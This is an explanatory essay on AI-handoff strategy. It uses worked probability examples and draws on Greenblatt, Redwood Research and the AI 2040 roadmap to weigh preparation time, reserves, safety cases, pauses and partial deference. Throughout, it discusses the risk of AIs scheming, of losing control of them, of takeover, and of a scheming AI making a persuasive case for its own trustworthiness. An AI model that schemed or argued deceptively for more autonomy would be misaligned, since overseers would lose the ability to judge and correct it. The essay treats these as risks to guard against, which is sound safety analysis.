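Keeping three months in reserve is the best choice. Moving one of those months to preparation would raise the chance that the AIs are good enough from 89% to 93%, but it would lower the chance that the reserve is long enough from 90% to 60%. The AIs need 2.4 months on average, but a reserve of 2.4 months is a worse choice than one month. Both are long enough if the AIs need one month and too short if they need three, so the longer reserve only takes 1.4 months away from preparation.

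A developer with a six-month lead has too little time for the case in which the AIs need nine months. A twelve-month lead is enough, but only if the developer cuts its preparation from nine months to three. At twelve months, the shorter and longer preparation plans are almost equally good. About four more days of lead would make them exactly equal, and with any more than that, reserving nine months for the AIs is better. Two sensible developers with the same beliefs and nearly the same lead could therefore follow very different timetables.

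### Why the average is a poor guide

The rows of the next table differ only in the spread of times the AIs might need. In each row, the average is 2.4 months and the developer has a six-month lead.

| Reserve the AIs might need | Best reserve to keep | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 months for certain | 2.4 months | 92% |
| 2 months (80%) or 4 months (20%) | 4 months | 82% |
| 1 month (60%), 3 months (30%) or 9 months (10%) | 3 months | 80% |
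| 1 month (90%) or 15 months (10%) | 1 month | 86% |

More uncertainty doesn't always justify a larger reserve. If the worst case needs 15 months, a developer with only six can't cover it, so it does best to prepare for the likely case and accept the remaining risk. A single best guess from experts is too little information to choose between these plans, so the developer should ask them how likely each length of reserve is to be enough. Greenblatt's guess that one month would give AIs with a good start a better than 90% chance partly answers this question, but he doesn't say whether more time would help in the other cases.

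It might help a developer to use part of its lead to find out how much reserve the AIs need. If a test could show this exactly but took one month away from preparation, a developer with a six-month lead would see little change in its chance of success, which would stay just over 80%. With a twelve-month lead, the test would raise the chance from 89.5% to about 98%, because the developer could keep nine months in reserve when the AIs needed them and prepare for longer when they didn't. But no such test exists, and a partial answer would help less.

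The example assumes that disaster always follows if the reserve runs out, which is too pessimistic. A rival might overtake the developer and still avoid a catastrophe. If rivals avoided one in half of such cases, a three-month reserve would give an 84% chance of success and a one-month reserve 77%. The one-month reserve is the better plan only if rivals would avoid a catastrophe in more than about three-quarters of such cases.

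The developer may also be wrong about its lead. If the lead is equally likely to be four or eight months, the average is still six, but three months of preparation leaves either one month or five, and the chance of success falls from 80% to 67%. Uncertainty about the reserve reduces the chance slightly less, so a developer has good reason to study its rivals as carefully as its own AIs.

On the other hand, the two ways of failing may overlap. If alignment turns out to be hard, the first AIs may be badly prepared in the same cases in which they would have needed nine months, and the developer would have failed then anyway. With complete overlap, the chance of success would be about 89% instead of 80%.

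### When to stop raising capability

The developer also has to decide at what level of capability to use its lead. It can delay now, while its AIs are fairly weak, or continue and delay later. If the developer has only a little time, Greenblatt would spend more of it at the highest level of capability the developer can make reasonably safe. AIs at that level can do more of the safety research, and they are more similar to the AIs the developer will defer to. He also expects that persuading others to grant more time will be easier once AIs are more capable, though he isn't sure.

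According to Redwood Research, a developer with about ten years of lead time should slow down somewhat throughout, spend part of the time at the highest capability level before handoff, and leave some for the AIs to use. With several decades, it could slow everything down, or pause immediately and work on approaches that don't rely on AIs.

With a short lead, the default is to stop at the minimum capability needed for handoff. A more capable AI poses a greater risk of scheming, and it does more harm if someone steals it or an insider uses it to seize power. Greenblatt also worries that managers might deploy an AI that staff could no longer control, even if the staff caught it scheming.

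Greenblatt accepts that the best capability level could in principle be higher than the minimum. Suppose AIs at the minimum level have a 20% chance of scheming and, if they aren't scheming, a 15% chance of failing through poor judgement. They would succeed 68% of the time. If more capable AIs have a 30% chance of scheming but only a 5% chance of failing through poor judgement, they would succeed 66.5% of the time. Changing any of these risks by a few points could reverse the order. Greenblatt expects the risks to be hard to estimate even when the decision has to be made, and he thinks companies are biased towards continuing, so he prefers a strong default of stopping at the minimum level.

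The AI 2040 roadmap lists some exceptions. A company might go further if it can still control its AIs and its research is limited by their ability rather than by the time people need to understand the results. It might also go further if it has a method it trusts to prevent scheming at the higher level but hasn't finished the other preparation. It might stop earlier if its lead is unusually long or its control methods fail too soon. Under the roadmap, though, a company with a short lead would accept some risk of losing control to have more time at the minimum level.

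A company could also use stronger AIs for preparation and still hand off to weaker ones. Greenblatt thinks this might make sense for safety work that people can check well and that benefits a lot from extra capability. But he doesn't trust AI companies to judge when it is worth the risk.

### When delay forces a company to build stronger AIs

Redwood Research worries that companies will keep raising capability while putting off the work that handoff requires, because training a more powerful AI sounds less frightening than handing over to the existing one. This makes the AIs riskier and can use up the lead in a way that is hard to stop.

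A company's AIs might need four months after handoff to deal with a reckless rival. The company could hand off with exactly four months left, but its managers hesitate for a month. That leaves three months, which is too little for the AIs, so the company spends another month training a more capable generation.

| The company's best AIs | Time they need | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Current generation | 4 months | 3 months |
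| Next generation | 2.5 months | 2 months |
| Generation after that | 1.5 months | 1 month |
| Last generation | 1 month | None |

Each generation of AIs is faster than the last but still arrives too late. The company also has no time to test any of them properly, so it would end up deferring to the most dangerous AIs it had ever built, with the weakest evidence that they were aligned.

A new generation helps only if it saves enough time to cover both the shortfall and its own training and testing. In the example, the company was one month short and training took another month, so the new generation had to save at least two months, but it saved only 1.5. If the new generation had needed 1.5 months instead of 2.5, the company would have finished in time. The gamble could therefore have succeeded, but the company would have been choosing a more capable AI because of its deadline, not because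 anyone thought that AI was safer.

To avoid the spiral, a company could work out in advance the latest date on which its existing AIs could still do the job. If it isn't ready to defer by that date, it should look for more time or another plan before it begins training anything stronger.

### The indifference point

According to Redwood Research, the AIs have to be good enough on the day of handoff to reach the indifference point, where deferring to them is as good a bet as carrying on without deferring. A company with a 5% chance of a good outcome without deferring would do better to defer if that gave it a 10% chance, even if the AIs were probably scheming.

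A company past this point may still do better to wait, so it has to compare handing off now with handing off later, as well as with never handing off. In the six-month example, handing off immediately succeeds 45% of the time. If never handing off would succeed only 20% of the time, handing off on the first day is the better of those two choices, but preparing for three months first is better still because it would raise the chance of success to 80%.

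The indifference point also moves when other people change their minds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments will agree to a long pause, which would end well 90% of the time, and the company's chance without a pause or a handoff is still 20%. Not deferring now has a 55% chance of ending well, so deferring to AIs with a 45% chance is no longer the better choice. Greenblatt points out that this is somewhat circular, since a persuasive case that deference is dangerous may win more time, which makes deference less attractive. Tests are therefore useful even when the AIs do badly on them, because the company can show the results to a government.

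At the other extreme, a company might become so sure its AIs are trustworthy that it should defer to them even with no rival. Waiting has downsides, since people die every day of diseases that AIs might help cure, and even a stable situation could break down. Greenblatt thinks it is unlikely that anyone will have good reason to be that confident.

### What an early failure rules out

A failed handoff in the first month is worse than one in the sixth, because an early catastrophe also removes the chance that something else would have solved the problem. The rival's project might have stalled, a government might have stepped in, or the competitors might have reached an agreement. The analysis so far has ignored this difference.

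Suppose that in the six-month example there is a 5% chance of such a lucky escape each month before handoff, and that an escape always leads to a good outcome. Handing off after three months then succeeds 83% of the time instead of 80%, and handing off after five months succeeds 67% of the time instead of 58%. The objection is right that the later date gains more, but the later date is still the worse choice unless the chance of an escape is above about 31% a month.

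The objection is much stronger against desperate handoffs. If deferring today had only a 20% chance of success, a company that waited six months would have a 26% chance of escaping the danger some other way. Anyone who proposes a desperate handoff therefore has to explain why nothing else is likely to help in the remaining time. Waiting can also bring bad luck, such as a rival arriving sooner than expected or someone stealing the company's AIs, so a fair comparison has to include both good and bad luck.

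### Will the AIs slow things down?

The AIs might decide within weeks of handoff to slow down, although people often expect everything to speed up once AIs no longer have to wait for human reviewers. If the AIs shared people's values, they would have the same reasons to think the pace was dangerous, and they might be better than people at negotiating a slowdown with rivals. A rival might also trust an AI more than a human negotiator if it could inspect how the AI works, though it would learn little with present methods.

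The effect on the reserve depends on who slows down. If the AIs persuade every rival to work at half speed, a three-month reserve lasts six months. If they slow only their own company, they use up the reserve as fast as before, and a larger reserve allows them to slow down.

The company's leaders may not let the AIs slow down or stop. Redwood Research describes leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no risk of takeover. Leaders like these might ignore the AIs' advice or order them to go as fast as they can, which would remove much of the benefit of deferring to a careful AI. It would be safer to agree before handoff on what the company will do if the AIs recommend stopping, although leaders who want to win could break that agreement.

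Careful AIs might even return decisions to people, for instance because they couldn't find a way to make their successors trustworthy. This would help only if people could still do the work. Staff who have spent months commenting on AI proposals may no longer be able to make good plans themselves, and their comments could still sound competent long after they lose that ability. Keeping people in practice would take staff time when the practice seemed least necessary.

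### Buying more time

The original example can also show what additional lead is worth, assuming the developer always divides it in the best way.

| Lead | Best preparation | Best reserve | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | 1 month | 49% |
| 4 months | 1 month | 3 months | 63% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 80% |
| 9 months | 6 months | 3 months | 88% |
| 12 months | 9 months | 3 months | 89.5% |
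| 15 months | 6 months | 9 months | 97.5% |

Going from three months of lead time to six adds about 31 percentage points, while going from nine to twelve adds less than two. Going from twelve to fifteen adds much more, because the developer then has enough time to cover the worst case and still prepare properly. A developer that saw little benefit from its last few months could therefore still benefit from further delay.

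For companies with the shortest leads, Greenblatt's Plan C aims for a quick handoff that might be "janky". The deal that Kokotajlo and his colleagues propose would instead slow research, make AI companies more open, and spread power among more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports.

According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, data centres that train the most advanced AIs would have to publish their designs, training methods and alignment techniques, while those that serve customers could stay private. This should speed up safety research, but it would also let rivals catch up, so the leading company would rely almost entirely on the treaty for time to make its AI trustworthy.

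Some readers of *AI 2040 Plan A* objected to this part. One worried that people could use newly published methods to make existing open models, which anyone can download, dangerously capable. Another observed that a country can't take back published research, and argued that uncertainty about the right policy is a reason to prefer plans that can change later. The second objection is particularly relevant when nobody knows how long alignment will take, since a treaty that failed after two years would leave everyone with the same methods and no one with much of a lead.

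### Waiting for a safety case

A company could refuse to go further until it had a good enough safety case, rather than choosing a date. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Redwood Research says that ideally there would be plenty of time at every stage, and something like a safety case would be required before each increase in capability, but it considers this unlikely.

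In the six-month example, if the company demands a 95% chance that its AIs are good enough, it needs 4.6 months of preparation. That leaves 1.4 months in reserve, and the overall chance of success falls to 57%. If it demands 99%, it needs 7.8 months, and the rival overtakes it before handoff. When nobody else has to meet the same standard, a strict standard for the first AIs can make the whole plan more dangerous.

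With enough time, the same standard works well. A company that wanted 95% and a nine-month reserve would need a 13.6-month lead. Safety cases are therefore most useful alongside a treaty or law that applies to every developer, so that a company that isn't ready can wait without falling behind its competitors.

Handoff criteria set in advance have some use even in a race. A company that has fixed a date for the handoff still needs to decide what to do if the tests go badly. If it has written down beforehand which results would rule out a handoff, its managers will find it harder to explain away a bad result in the last week. The company could lower its standard as time runs out, provided that it records how much risk it is accepting.

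### Deferring in part

Partial deference protects against some of the AIs' mistakes but slows the AIs down. Suppose it doubles the reserve they need, to two, six or eighteen months. If human checks prevented none of the failures, the best available plan with a six-month lead would succeed only about 56% of the time.

Suppose the checks do help, and the company starts partial deference immediately and keeps all six months in reserve. To match the original plan's 80%, people would have to prevent about 78% of the failures that would otherwise come from AIs that weren't good enough. That might be realistic if the main problem were careless work that people can spot, but much less so if the AIs were scheming or had subtly poor judgement.

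Redwood Research doubts that the standard for trusting AIs would be much lower if a company left only the most important strategic decisions to people and had the AIs advise on them. Those people would still depend on the AIs to understand the situation, so bad advice could be nearly as harmful as a bad decision.

Partial deference makes more sense when mistakes are easy to notice and do little damage. Greenblatt wouldn't delay long because of problems like these. He would let people and AIs work side by side, then see whether the AIs were worth the computing power they used. The company could also ask the AIs to argue that deferring to them is safe, if giving them the access they need to do so isn't too risky. It would have to give that argument less weight than it seemed to deserve, since a scheming AI would try to make it convincing.

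### Pausing, emulating people or falling behind

Redwood Research's earlier plan for an imaginary developer named Magma includes two endings in which AIs don't simply replace the human researchers. The leading developers might agree to pause for more than about four months, or Magma might let a competitor overtake it. In the six-month example, a four-month pause for everyone would raise the best chance of success from 80% to about 89%. Nearly all the remaining risk would come from the case where the AIs need nine months.

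A company that let itself fall behind could put all its resources into safety and offer the resulting methods to whoever took the lead. Giving up its position would also show governments that it was serious about the danger. The AI 2040 roadmap's main doubt is that competitors might not use the methods properly, though it warns that companies have a selfish reason to believe this. It also considers it politically unlikely that a company would choose to fall behind, because chief executives will want to stay ahead.

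*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers a worldwide halt that might last decades. Before halting, countries would build the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. This order is useful when the cost is uncertain, because countries could start building that ability before they agreed on whether to halt or for how long.

A company would have to start developing emulated human minds long before the last month to be able to switch to them if its handoff plan failed. Greenblatt doesn't yet know how anyone would decide that the technology was promising enough to invest in. AIs could do much of the engineering, either under strict control or after the company had made reasonably sure they weren't scheming. Relying on AIs that probably aren't scheming would be attractive if preventing scheming is much easier than producing AIs with good enough judgement for full deference.

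The value of a long pause also depends on how it ends. AI 2040 describes an alternative called Plan S, in which governments freeze AI capability but let chip factories keep growing slowly under regulation. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* argued that this could do more harm than good, because if the agreement collapsed after several decades, developers would have far more computing power and AI would advance much faster than it would have without the pause.

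If progress is twice as fast, a six-month lead over a rival shrinks to three months, but people still need just as long to check the work. In the example, the best chance of success would fall from 80% to about 69%, even if the faster AIs needed a reserve only half as long. The commenter would therefore ban research into more efficient chips during the pause and reduce the number of chips and factories, so that a country that left the agreement would take as long as possible to start again.
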